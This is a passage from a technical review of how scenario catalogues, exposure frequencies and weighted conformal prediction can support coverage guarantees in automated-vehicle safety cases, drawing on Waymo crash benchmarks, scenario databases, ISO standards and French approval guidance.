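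The correction also changed as the service grew. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset neighbourhood, where human crash rates are relatively low, and the ratio was below 1. A comparison with the county average would then have made the cars look safer relative to human drivers than they were. The ratio rose above 1 as the service spread to the north-east. In Arizona, an earlier fleet that drove only in the suburb of Chandler had a ratio of 1.01, compared with 1.14 for the later fleet across greater Phoenix.

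Chen and colleagues had human-driven mileage by time of day only for San Francisco, and only from 2016. The last column gives the rate of police-reported crashes relative to the daily average.

| Time | Waymo miles | Human miles | Relative crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 am to 6 am | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 am to 3.30 pm | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3.30 pm to 6.30 pm | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
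| 6.30 pm to 3 am | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the last column by Waymo's miles raises the benchmark by 7 per cent. It raises the benchmark rate of crashes with an airbag deployment by 16 per cent and lowers the rate of fatal crashes by 2 per cent, with a wide margin of error.

Chen and colleagues couldn't combine the two corrections, because the federal traffic estimates don't record the time of day. Multiplying 1.38 by 1.07 gives 1.48, but that figure would be valid only if the difference between day and night were the same in every part of the city. They also didn't adjust for weather, season or day of the week. Waymo's cars stop operating in the heaviest rain and fog, and no data show how many miles people drive in those conditions. The calculation treats all streets within a map cell alike, and Chen and colleagues warn that coarse cells can hide part of the difference between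 the fleets.

The published intervals omit some of this uncertainty. For police-reported crashes in San Francisco, the 90 per cent interval for the ratio is 1.35 to 1.41, but the resampling used to compute it varies only the crashes and treats the estimated human mileage in every cell as exact.

Nobody can observe the matched benchmark directly because no group of ordinary drivers follows Waymo's routes and hours. Human ride-hailing drivers come closest to doing so. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 San Francisco benchmark that Flannagan and colleagues built from a human ride-hailing fleet, but do not test their own figure against it.

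The choice of benchmark matters little for the largest differences between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo (2026) claims that its cars have 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and 82 per cent fewer involving motorcyclists. If the benchmark behind these figures were 38 per cent too high, the reductions would still be about 90 and 75 per cent. The adjustment matters more for small differences and for severe crashes, where data are scarce.

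Other researchers can repeat the calculation only if companies publish their mileage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that US federal rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles driven. As of December 2025, Waymo was the only company they knew of that had released both, with mileage for each map cell. Waymo (2025) lists downloads that include miles and benchmark crashes for the matched comparison. By June 2026, Waymo had recorded 271.3 million driverless miles. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, extends the human benchmarks from surface streets to freeways.

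Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for driverless and human-driven cars. This comparison can't replace one based on exposure, because a crash type's share can fall while its rate rises if the rates of other types rise faster. Another workaround replaces miles driven with the number of crashes of a type that the technology should not affect. Scanlon and colleagues consider this unsuitable for fully automated vehicles because the system controls all of the driving and could affect every type of crash.

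### SUNRISE and scenario.center: exposure in current databases

The European research project SUNRISE has developed a framework for assessing automated vehicles that draws on several scenario databases. In a review for the project, De Gelder and colleagues suggest using exposure as a weight in the safety case, and add that monitoring after deployment could verify the assumed exposures. They do not report a vehicle for which anyone has used exposure this way.

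MUSICC stores an exposure value with each scenario. In the SUNRISE review, De Gelder and colleagues see little use in this, because exposure depends on the vehicle's ODD. Cut-ins that occur five times an hour on a motorway may be much rarer on a shuttle's route through a village. A database could instead store the number of encounters, the hours of recording and the recording conditions, so that each developer could calculate a rate from recordings made in conditions similar to those of their deployment.

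Developers can already get some of this from *scenario.center*, a database with ties to SUNRISE. Schuldes, Glasmacher and Eckstein (2024) built a public demonstration of it at RWTH Aachen University using 13,499 recorded paths of road users at four German intersections. Their software divided the recordings into 7,538 segments, each from one vehicle's viewpoint, and found 59,253 interactions between pairs of road users, such as following or crossing. They checked 150 interactions by hand and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2 per cent.

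The database stores distributions of parameters as well as individual cases. A developer can filter it by scenario type and draw new test cases with realistic combinations of values from the distributions, which correspond to p(x) in the MUSICC rule. Schuldes and colleagues describe two other databases, Sakura and ADScene, that also derive parameter distributions from recorded motorway traffic. They add that another database, Safety Pool, can't combine several scenarios of the same type into one distribution.

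p(x) can depend on location. At one of the four intersections, where the speed limit was 30 km/h instead of 50, a smaller share of crossing conflicts had a short time to collision. A distribution pooled over all four depends on how much traffic the researchers happened to record at each, so a developer whose route has mainly 30 km/h zones would need to filter or reweight it.

The paper gives no encounter rates, the e in the MUSICC rule. A camera fixed above an intersection can show what share of crossings involve a conflict, but not how many such intersections a vehicle passes in an hour. If the share were 10 per cent and a shuttle passed 30 similar intersections an hour, its exposure would be three conflicts an hour. The figure of 30 has to come from the shuttle's route. Schuldes and colleagues ran some of the scenarios with a simulated cruise control, which came closer to other vehicles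 than the recorded drivers had. They did not compare the results with the record of a deployed system.

Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, show how data from deployed vehicles could update such frequencies. Each vehicle reports how often it encounters each class of driving situation, and the manufacturer pools the counts. If class i makes up a share p_i of the driving and has passed t_i tests without a failure, the estimated failure probability is

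sum over i of p_i / (2 + t_i)

Suppose a vehicle has passed 998 tests on gentle bends and 98 on sharp ones. In a city where 10 per cent of bends are sharp, the estimated failure probability is 0.9/1000 + 0.1/100 = 0.0019. If the fleet moves to a city where 40 per cent are sharp, the estimate rises to 0.0046, although neither the software nor the test results have changed. Another 208 successful tests on sharp bends would bring it back to 0.0019. As with any weighting by class, the estimate would not change if the new city's sharp bends were harder than the old city's. Haensel and colleagues evaluated their method with data from two real cities.

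### Comparison of the four attempts

| Attempt | What the frequencies weight | Source of the frequencies | Result | Check against independent field outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSICC | Severe outcomes in simulated scenarios | Left to others | A pass-fail rule and a software prototype | None |
| Michigan | Crashes in simulated encounters | Recorded driving in south-east Michigan | Claimed saving of 300 to 100,000 times | None; compared with ordinary simulation |
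| Waymo | Human crash rates by place or time | The taxis' own mileage and public traffic estimates | Benchmark for police-reported crashes up 14 to 38 per cent by place | None for the matched benchmark, although it uses real crashes |
| SUNRISE and scenario.center | Test results, as a proposal | Recordings for parameter values; no encounter rates | Distributions from four intersections | None |

A direct check would compare the crash rate predicted from a reweighted catalogue with the same system's crash rate on the road. It would need a large fleet. If the catalogue predicted two crashes per million miles, 10 million miles should bring about 20 crashes, but chance alone could produce anything from 12 to 29. A prediction that was wrong by a third could easily pass. With 100 million miles, the range narrows to roughly 172 to 228 crashes, or 14 per cent either way. Waymo has driven far enough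 for this comparison, and the road crash rate can be calculated from its published crashes and mileage. An outside researcher would still need the company's scenario results and the exposure assigned to each scenario.

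## Where reweighting breaks down

Reweighting a catalogue assumes that each cell has the same contents in the catalogue and on the road. It also needs current frequencies for the deployed system, enough cases for the permitted failure rate, and a list that includes every important condition. Any of these requirements can go unmet while scenario coverage stays at 100 per cent.

### Different cases in the same cell

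Suppose the system's miscoverage on wet nights is 20 per cent in light rain and 60 per cent in heavy rain. Most of the catalogue's wet nights have light rain, perhaps because the test drivers stopped driving in heavy rain. The last column gives the average for the recovery service, whose mix is 10 per cent dry days, 20 per cent dry nights, 20 per cent wet days and 50 per cent wet nights.

| | Light rain | Heavy rain | Miscoverage on wet nights | Recovery service |
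|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage | 20% | 60% | | |
| Share of wet nights in the catalogue | 75% | 25% | 30% | 16.9% |
| Share of wet nights in the field | 40% | 60% | 44% | 23.9% |

A developer who knows the frequencies of all four cells exactly would still report 16.9 per cent, 7 percentage points too low. When a cell contains two kinds of case, the error in the average is

q_k × (change in the share of the harder kind) × (difference in miscoverage) = 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.07

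The same change in the rain adds only 0.4 points for the office worker, who makes 3 per cent of trips on wet nights.

A new threshold has the same problem. If errors follow an exponential distribution within each type of rain, the reweighted threshold for a 10 per cent target is about 2.6 metres, but actual miscoverage for the recovery service would be about 16.6 per cent.

Bhattacharyya and Barber give an example in which the assumption is reasonable. A study recruits students from a city's schools, and some schools are more willing to take part than others. If the researchers choose students at random within each school, one weight per school corrects the imbalance. A vehicle developer, however, can rarely choose at random from all the wet nights in her deployment. She has to use the wet nights her test fleet happened to encounter, or stage them on a track.

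The contents of one scenario category can vary considerably between crash and driving records. For turns at intersections, Ali and colleagues found that motorcycles and heavy vehicles made up a much larger share of the other road users in fatal crashes than in their other data. The crashes in SHRP 2, the US naturalistic driving study, included far more single-vehicle incidents than the police records of more severe crashes. Lighting also varied between sources. Catalogues that fill their "turn at intersection" cell from different sources among these therefore contain different turns.

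In catalogues built from trigger events, whether an encounter is saved can also depend on whether the system was right. Suppose the system misses the truth in 300 of 1,000 encounters on wet nights. A recorder saves an encounter only if the test driver brakes hard, which happens in 150 of the misses and 35 of the other encounters. Miscoverage is then 81 per cent among the saved encounters, compared with 30 per cent among all of them. If the trigger is the vehicle's own emergency brake, miscoverage can instead look too low, because the brake may not activate when the system fails to see the obstacle. If 15 misses and 140 other encounters were saved, miscoverage would appear to be about 10 per cent. Reweighting the wet-night cell does not change either figure.

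SHRP 2 also found its crashes and near-crashes through triggers. According to Ali and colleagues, an algorithm flagged harsh accelerations, swerves and activations of safety systems, and analysts then checked the video. SHRP 2 also has a random sample of driving. A developer with such a sample can estimate how likely the recorder is to save each kind of case and correct for it.

### Smaller cells and fewer cases

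If the developer has recorded the intensity of the rain, she can divide wet nights into two cells. In a catalogue with 250 wet nights, about 188 have light rain and 62 have heavy rain. Light-rain nights make up 20 per cent of the recovery service's deployment, and heavy-rain nights make up 30 per cent. Weighting the two cells separately removes the 7-point error, but it raises the standard error of the reweighted average from 1.5 to 2.0 points and reduces the effective sample size of the 1,000-case catalogue from 735 to 494, because 62 cases now carry 30 per cent of the weight.

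The split is worthwhile here, but repeated splitting soon leaves too little data in each group. Suppose the developer adds more two-level variables, such as worn lane markings or spray from lorries. For each one, the harder level makes up 25 per cent of wet nights in the catalogue and 60 per cent in the field, and the variables are independent. The table shows the effect on the 250 wet nights.

| Variables used to split wet nights | Cells | Expected cases in the hardest cell | Its share of wet nights in the field | Effective sample size |
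|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 250 | 100% | 250 |
| 1 | 2 | 62 | 60% | 151 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 36% | 91 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 22% | 55 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 13% | 33 |

With four variables, a single recorded drive would have to represent 13 per cent of all wet nights. Each split also requires another measured frequency. It is therefore best to split a cell only by variables that affect the errors and differ in frequency between the catalogue and the field. The catalogue's labelled cases show whether a variable affects the errors, and unlabelled field data show whether its frequency differs.

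### Variables that nobody recorded

The developer can't split cells by a variable that is missing from her data. Suppose heavy rain makes errors larger, but neither the catalogue nor the field log records how hard it rained. Both would then contain only "wet night", and the counts would look correct.

Field cases with known true answers would reveal the problem. She would need to compare about 100 of them with the catalogue's 250 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that miscoverage on wet nights is 44 per cent in the field rather than 30, using a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. Each case needs an accurate measurement of the distance to the car ahead, so collecting 100 is much more work than counting 100 wet nights.

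Lou and Luo conclude that labelled audits are the only way to check whether outcomes for given inputs have changed. In one of their experiments, a failure went undetected even though only the inputs had changed. They calibrated a classifier of clothing images, then tested it on data with more of the images that were hard for it to classify. The aim was for true miscoverage to exceed 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent of trials. It exceeded 10 per cent in 6.5 per cent of trials when the weighting model used several measures of the classifier's uncertainty, and in 28.0 per cent when the model used only the classifier's raw class probabilities. The effective sample size stayed at about 80 per cent of the full sample, so it did not reveal the problem.

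Weighting can still work when the shift in the data is natural. Lou and Luo also tested predictions of household wealth from satellite images, with calibration and test data from different countries. Their weighted method exceeded 10 per cent miscoverage in 1.6 per cent of 747 trials, compared with 26 to 29 per cent for two unweighted methods. Any differences between countries in how images relate to wealth were too small to undermine the result. The trials included only data splits in which the inputs overlapped sufficiently.

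### A system that changes its own exposure

A catalogue's frequencies often come from human driving, but an automated vehicle may encounter a different mix of situations because it drives differently. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) estimated the crash rate of a modelled automated vehicle from recorded human lane changes. It calculated that 1,000 simulated miles contained as many challenging encounters as 2 to 20 million miles on the road. This conversion is correct only if people cut in front of an automated vehicle the same way they cut in front of each other.

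*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares cut-ins in front of Waymo's cars with cut-ins in front of nearby human-driven vehicles, using 25,906 short recordings from Waymo's cars on highways and main roads. The recordings contain 706 cut-ins of the first kind and 3,172 of the second. The median gap between the vehicle cutting in and the one behind was 7.58 metres when the one behind was a Waymo car and 9.57 metres when it was human-driven. When the vehicle behind was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres per hour, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so speed alone does not explain the difference.

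| Gap at cut-in | In front of the Waymo car | In front of human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| 5 to 10 m | 58.9% | 37.4% |
| 10 m or more | 32.0% | 48.2% |

A model based on the human figures would underweight gaps of 5 to 10 metres and overweight gaps under 5 metres, each by a factor of about 1.6. The two errors could nearly cancel. If miscoverage were 30, 10 and 2 per cent in the three ranges, the average would be 9.3 per cent for the Waymo car and 9.0 per cent for human drivers. But for a system that fails only at gaps under 5 metres, the human figures would overstate the failure rate by more than half.

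Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers exploit a car they expect to yield, or that they perceive less risk because it brakes reliably. The evidence that these cut-ins are more dangerous is weaker than the gaps suggest. They interpret the larger speed difference as a more aggressive approach, but in 91.4 per cent of cut-ins in front of the Waymo car, the other vehicle was at least as fast, so the gap was steady or growing at that moment.

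The data do not show whether drivers cut in front of the Waymo car more often than in front of a human-driven vehicle. Alhuraish and colleagues report 4.5 times as many cut-ins per recording in front of human drivers as in front of the Waymo car, and attribute this to the Waymo car's longer following distance. But each recording has one Waymo car and may contain many human-driven vehicles. If, on average, more than 4.5 of those vehicles were in a position to be cut in front of, the Waymo car had more cut-ins per vehicle. Its longer following distance might also leave more room for other drivers to cut in.

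The recordings last 9.1 seconds each and total about 65 hours, which gives roughly 11 cut-ins an hour in front of the Waymo car. TNO counted 4.7 an hour on its test route. The roads and definitions differed, and short recordings give a correct rate only if they are a random sample of all driving.

Route choice and handovers also change exposure by removing cases. Suppose the recovery service switches to human drivers whenever it rains heavily at night, which removes 30 per cent of its trips. Of the remaining trips, 14 per cent are on dry days and about 29 per cent each are on dry nights, wet days and wet nights with light rain. True miscoverage drops from 23.9 to 8.4 per cent. If the developer updates the four frequencies but keeps the catalogue's 30 per cent miscoverage for wet nights, she will calculate 11.3 per cent. Her figure is too high because the handover made wet nights less frequent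 and also removed those with heavy rain, which the catalogue's rate still includes. The 8.4 per cent leaves out the risk on trips that the human drivers took over.

### What theory offers for feedback

In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) extended weighted conformal prediction to models that influence their own future inputs. They call this feedback covariate shift and give automated driving with computer vision as one example. Their main application is protein design, where a model learns from measured proteins and then helps choose a new protein to make.

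The method tries each possible answer for the new case. For each answer, it gives every case in the data a weight. The weight is the probability that a model trained on the other cases and the new one would lead to that case's input, divided by the probability of that input in the original data. The prediction set has its full coverage guarantee if these probabilities are known and the distribution of answers for a given input stays the same.

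A protein designer can calculate the probabilities needed for reweighting because her own algorithm selects the next protein. But what happens next on the road depends partly on other drivers, and nobody has a formula for how they will react to a new version of a car's software.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) proves that a weighted method can in theory handle any joint probability density of the data, including one produced by many rounds of feedback. The weight of a case is the probability that it came last, given the set of observed values but not their order. Calculating it directly means adding up the joint density over every possible order, and ten calibration cases plus one new case have about 40 million orders. The paper also derives practical versions for algorithms that select their own data, which work because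 the selection rule is known. These versions maintained coverage in simulated protein design and in active learning, where a model chooses which cases to label next. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the difficulty of evaluating quantities like these weights has held back practical use, especially when the inputs have many dimensions.

A new threshold can itself cause feedback by changing the traffic the car meets. Suppose that deploying a car with a threshold of t metres changes the traffic so that the car then needs a threshold of 1.0 + 0.5t metres. If the threshold starts at 1.8 metres and is updated each time, it rises to 1.9, then 1.95, and settles at 2.0. With a factor of 1.1 instead of 0.5, it would rise to 3.0, 4.3 and 5.7 metres and keep growing.

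Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study when such a process can support a guarantee. They look for a stable predictor, one that is still the best choice for the data that its own deployment produces. The strength of the feedback is a number L, defined by

total variation distance between the data from two predictors ≤ L × distance between the predictors

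If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but takes about 1/(1−L)² times as much data, which is 4 times as much for L = 0.5 and 100 times as much for L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such environment without sometimes returning every possible answer. The proof constructs two environments with yes-or-no outcomes. The two look almost the same whichever predictor is deployed, but in the stable state nearly all outcomes are "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The developer therefore can't reliably tell from a finite sample which state to expect.

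This is a worst-case result, and a particular system with strong feedback might still settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their theory on controlled examples and partly synthetic credit data, so their results give no value of L for traffic. They also assume that the data depend on the predictor but not on the conformal threshold. A car whose planner avoids the whole prediction interval would violate this assumption.

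Their practical advice does apply to cars. The developer should freeze the system, deploy it, and only then collect the calibration data. A supervised pilot comes close to this, although safety drivers end some encounters early. Running the software passively while a human drives does not help, because the human's driving still determines the frequencies. Even good pilot data apply only to one version of the system, because the next release may drive differently.

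### Frequencies that drift

Seasons change the mix of conditions even if the vehicle and its routes stay the same. The table shows a shuttle service that runs equally often in summer and winter.

| | Dry day | Dry night | Wet day | Wet night | Average miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 80% | 10% | 8% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Winter | 35% | 25% | 15% | 25% | 9.6% |
| Whole year | 57.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 13.5% | 5.9% |

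If the developer reweights to the whole year and reports 5.9 per cent, the figure is correct for the year but too low for every winter trip. A safety case has to specify the period its average covers. One year of logs also contains only one winter, so even thousands of winter trips can't show the developer how much winters differ.

Expansion can change frequencies faster than the seasons do. For example, Waymo's matched crash benchmark rose relative to the ordinary one when the company's Arizona fleet expanded beyond Chandler. More than 90% of the driverless miles Waymo had recorded by June 2026 came after the period the benchmark analysis covered, so a frequency table based only on the earlier miles would omit most of the company's driverless driving.

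Adding up all past data makes the table slow to reflect changes in the mix of trips. Suppose a company has logged a million trips like the office worker's in one city and 100,000 like the recovery service's in another, and now runs half of its trips in each city. The average miscoverage is 4.1 per cent across the cumulative log, but 9.9 per cent for the current mix.

Using only recent data reduces this delay but increases chance error. Suppose about 20 per cent of trips take place on wet nights, and this share rises by one percentage point a week during autumn. With 500 independent trips a week, using the average of the last two weeks to predict the next week's share gives a root mean square error of about 2.0 points. An eight-week average has less chance error but is typically 4.5 points too low. In practice, trips on the same night share the same weather, so the two-week estimate would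 be less precise than this.

A new road type is harder to handle than a change in shares, because the old catalogue may contain no cases of it. If a service adds freeways to a catalogue built for city streets, the freeway cell is empty, and no finite threshold can guarantee a 10 per cent target once freeways make up more than 10 per cent of the deployment. But the operator knows in advance when such a change will happen and can restrict the service until there are enough freeway cases. The same applies to a change in the ODD, such as permission to drive in heavier rain.

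Online methods adjust the threshold as results come in. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) describes one by Gibbs and Candès that continuously re-estimates a single parameter. In simplified form, the threshold rises after each miss and falls slightly after each success. For a 10 per cent target, each rise is nine times as large as each fall, so the threshold is steady when one case in ten is a miss. This method needs no cell frequencies, but it needs the true answer for each case soon after the prediction. Such methods would offer little protection on the first icy night of the year because, as Prinster and colleagues point out, they react to failures that have already happened and their guarantees are most meaningful in the long run.

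### Very low failure rates

The examples so far use a target failure rate of 10 per cent, but safety cases often need much lower rates. At 0.1 per cent, one heavily weighted case can determine the threshold.

Suppose the developer reweights the office worker's log of 1,000 trips for the recovery service. Its 30 wet nights represent half of the deployment, so each has a weight of 1/60, or 1.7 per cent. The threshold can leave out no more than 0.1 per cent of the total weight, so if the largest error occurred on a wet night, which is very likely, the threshold has to equal that error. A new wet night has a 1 in 31 chance of a larger error, so the average miscoverage is about 0.5 × 1/31 = 1.6 per cent, or 16 times the target.

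With 250 wet nights in the catalogue, miscoverage is still about 0.2 per cent, twice the target. The developer needs 499 wet nights to reach 0.1 per cent on average, and about 500,000 to reach one in a million. The threshold also depends on a single label, so if someone recorded the distance incorrectly on the night with the largest error, the threshold is wrong for the whole fleet.

A guarantee for the specific calibration set in hand requires even more data. It needs a raised level, which must stay below 100 per cent or the prediction set will contain every answer. Pournaderi calculates that one of the paper's bounds meets this condition only with at least 1,100 calibration cases, given a largest weight of 4, a permitted miscoverage of 5 per cent and 95 per cent confidence. The same inequality requires about 56,000 cases for a permitted miscoverage of 0.1 per cent and 56 million for one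 in a million.

Oversampling dangerous encounters in simulation reduces the number of tests needed, but the weights that correct for the oversampling still depend on how often those encounters occur in traffic. If a condition makes up one case in 100,000, estimating its frequency to within 30 per cent takes about 43 occurrences, and observing that many takes about 4.3 million independent field cases.

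A low target also makes every other assumption more important. A condition that occurs in 0.1 per cent of cases and causes a miss half the time adds 0.05 percentage points to the average miss rate. This hardly matters if the target is 10 per cent, but it uses half the allowance if the target is 0.1 per cent.

### Conditions missing from the list

If the developer knows that a cell exists but has no calibration cases for it, the weighted method can treat the cell's scores as infinite. The method doesn't do this for a condition that nobody listed. Field cases with that condition end up in a listed cell, or the software that extracts scenarios leaves them out.

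Low sun is an example of the first outcome. Suppose the sun shines directly into the camera on 5 per cent of the office worker's dry days, and miscoverage on those days is 40 per cent. The catalogue has no such cases, because its variables describe only rain and darkness. The log counts these trips as dry days, which have 1 per cent miscoverage in the catalogue. The estimated average is therefore 2.8 per cent, while the true average is 4.2 per cent. Scenario coverage, the effective sample size and the count of unseen cells would all look normal.

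The motorway recordings of de Gelder and colleagues, in which about a quarter of the time matched no scenario category, illustrate the second. If a developer measured frequencies only within the matched three-quarters and calculated miscoverage of 2.8 per cent, the figure for all driving time could be anywhere from 2.1 to 27.1 per cent. De Gelder and colleagues note that such a gap must be investigated further to determine whether important categories are missing. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would label this time, but the developer would still need test results for it.

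Bhattacharyya and Barber calculate the cost of missing groups for a developer who wants the average over all groups, with equal weight for each, but doesn't know how many exist. If she spreads the weight over the groups she has seen, the guaranteed coverage falls by up to

(1-alpha) × share of groups not seen

plus a small term for the size of the groups. If she has seen 45 of 50 groups and the target is 90 per cent, the first part alone is 9 percentage points. To calculate it, however, she needs to know that there are 50.

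One remedy is to abstain on unfamiliar inputs, as the selective version of kernel mean matching does. Lou and Luo show that their bound still holds for the remaining cases if the decision to abstain depends only on the inputs. In one experiment with only ten calibration cases, their method found no acceptable threshold in 93 per cent of trials and returned none. A detector of unfamiliar inputs may flag a new kind of vehicle or road surface but miss conditions that resemble familiar ones and still cause large errors.

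### Which failures more field data would cure

The table ranks the failures from easiest to hardest to fix with field data. Unlabelled data contain the conditions of each case, and labelled data also contain the true answer.

| Failure | Field data that would help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure depends on the system | Unlabelled data from the deployed version | A new release can change the frequencies |
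| Frequencies drift | A continuous supply of unlabelled data | Estimates lag behind, and future changes are unknown |
| Contents of a cell differ | Unlabelled data for recorded variables, labelled data for the rest | Small cells, and the cost of labels |
| Conditions are missing from the list | Labelled random samples | Conditions too rare to appear in the sample |
| Failure rate is very low | Very large labelled samples | The required number is often out of reach |

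For the last three failures, counting more field cases in the existing cells would make the estimate more precise but leave it wrong. A random sample of labelled field cases avoids this because it includes light rain, heavy rain and low sun in their actual proportions, whether or not anyone listed them. If the recovery service's true miscoverage is 23.9 per cent, an estimate from 400 randomly sampled trips would have a standard error of 2.1 points. That would be precise enough to cast serious doubt on a reweighted estimate of 16.9 per cent with a standard error of 1.5 points.

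The sample can't replace the catalogue, though. Of 400 random trips by the office worker, only about 12 would be on wet nights, compared with 250 in the catalogue. If the target rate is 0.1 per cent, we would need about 10,000 labelled trips to have a good chance of noticing that the true rate was twice as high.

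## How a safety case can state the claims separately

An assessor who sees only a scenario coverage figure can't tell which of these failures the developer has ruled out. The developer can show this by stating each condition for the bound as a separate claim with its own evidence. Standards already contain most of the vocabulary for these claims, although some of their requirements concern only which conditions are present.

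### Presence and frequency in the ISO standards

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to analyse how much of the test space the scenarios cover. A scenario coverage figure is enough for this comparison.

The comparison is also with the ODD rather than the TOD, so a data set can cover the whole ODD and still lack conditions that the vehicle will meet. ISO notes that, in practice, no ODD definition will include everything that occurs in the TOD.

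ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers frequency under representativeness. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues quote its definition, which requires that the "distribution of data corresponds to the information in the environment" and that the data are free of biases. The specification lists nine data properties, including representativeness, completeness, temporality and the independence of data sets. Temporality matters when frequencies change over time, and independence matters when a catalogue and a field log come from the same recordings.

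Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that existing work uses the word "environment" for both the ODD and the TOD. A shuttle's data could match the mix of conditions across all the towns in its ODD but not the mix on its actual route. They also mention a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that requires representativeness and coverage but doesn't specify how to quantify representativeness.

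The ISO (2024) specification sets no general level of acceptable risk because, according to its introduction, AI applications vary too much and change too fast for detailed requirements that would achieve one. It focuses on principles for an argument specific to each project, so the developer has to justify how closely the data need to match the deployment. Its chapter on operation covers collecting field data and periodically re-evaluating the argument.

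The scope of ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) lists frequency, criticality and complexity as example criteria for evaluating test cases, and mentions coverage separately. As with Musa's operational profile, a rough frequency may be good enough for choosing tests but too inaccurate for a safety bound.

Aviation also uses the terms completeness and representativeness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ran a research project from 2022 to 2024 to find concrete ways for applicants to comply with its guidance on machine learning, and the first task covered these two properties of data. EASA extended the guidance to a further level of AI applications in March 2024.

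### A worked example with stop signs

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies part of the specification to software that detects stop signs. A safety analysis first sets the number of signs that the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the vehicle's exposure, the number of signs it will encounter in that distance, gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The MUSICC rule uses the same division.

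Hawkins considers the vehicle's braking distance and the number of camera frames in which each sign appears, and requires correct detection in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres of a sign. He then sets requirements for the data's relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components, uses the same four criteria.

Completeness requires samples of each viable combination of six features. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three, which makes 1,728 combinations. If all of them were viable for each of the 43 types of sign in the data, covering each once would take 74,304 images. The original collection has about 52,000. Hawkins adds synthetic images to make up for the shortage of heavy rain.

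Balance requires equal numbers of each type of sign, so the developers discard some of the many speed-limit signs and merge rare wildlife warnings into one class. This deliberately removes the natural frequencies to help the model learn rare signs. Relevance comes closest to representativeness, but its two example requirements concern the camera and the types of sign found on British roads. None of these requirements covers the share of signs that the vehicle will pass in fog.

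The share of frames with dense fog affects whether the system meets the 95 per cent requirement. Suppose detection fails in 2 per cent of frames in clear air and 20 per cent in dense fog. The average failure rate is within the permitted 5 per cent only if at most one frame in six has dense fog.

Hawkins partly avoids this problem by requiring the model to perform well over the full range of each feature. A developer who shows this for each combination separately doesn't need frequencies, just as she wouldn't if every cell had its own threshold. An average over the whole verification set is not enough, especially because Hawkins supplements that set with images of extreme conditions and difficult combinations, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light.

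### Frequency in approval rules

French guidance combines a criterion weighted by frequency with tests that ignore frequency. In DGITM's *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), the overall criterion is

sum over n of F(A_n) × S[R(A_n)] ≤ Ref

where A_n is a hazard, such as a pedestrian crossing ahead, and F(A_n) is its frequency. R(A_n) is the system's response, S is the severity of any resulting accident, and Ref is the reference level. Like the number of misses per hour, this sum depends on the total number of hazards as well as their mix.

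DGITM also allows specific scenarios that qualify for other reasons, including high criticality despite low frequency. For these, the system's response must lie within fixed limits:

R1 ≤ R(A_n) ≤ R2

The scenario's frequency doesn't affect the result. DGITM considers this approach suitable for traffic rules, such as stopping at a stop sign, because a probabilistic criterion would mean accepting some rate of violations. The specific scenarios supplement the weighted sum.

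The frequencies can change between the approval of a vehicle and its use on a particular route, so DGITM recalculates the sum for the vehicle, the technical system and the final service. To reduce this work, a manufacturer can assume unfavourable frequencies, such as the weather of a northern region. This version of the worst-case limits described earlier works only if the manufacturer discloses the frequencies it assumed. DGITM worries that outside assessors will find companies' own ratings opaque. It considers a standard set of a few dozen scenarios with prescribed frequencies and severities, but notes that the authorities would need data to justify them.

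European Union regulation 2022/1426, as adopted in August 2022, also has requirements of both kinds. According to DGITM's extracts, manufacturers must set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking account of accident data and the performance of careful human drivers where available. They must also generate scenarios that cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations. A risk criterion expressed as a rate requires frequencies as weights, whereas the duty to cover foreseeable situations requires them only to decide which situations to include. The United Nations rule for automated lane keeping also refers to reasonably foreseeable events, which TNO's method defines by a minimum rate of occurrence.

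Some existing exposure ratings are too coarse to bound average miscoverage tightly. DGITM reproduces the classes from ISO 26262, in which E2 means less than 1 per cent of average operating time, E3 means 1 to 10 per cent and E4 means more than 10 per cent. In the four-cell example, miscoverage is 30 per cent on wet nights. If wet nights are in class E3, they could add from 0.3 to 3 percentage points to average miscoverage. If they are in class E4, they could add more than 3 points and as many as 30. The classes are shares of time, so a developer whose cases are encounters would also have to convert them to shares of encounters.

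### Four claims and what would defeat them

A coverage guarantee for deployment requires four claims. For each claim, the table gives the evidence, a defeater (a finding that would remove the claim's support) and the monitoring that would detect the defeater.

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
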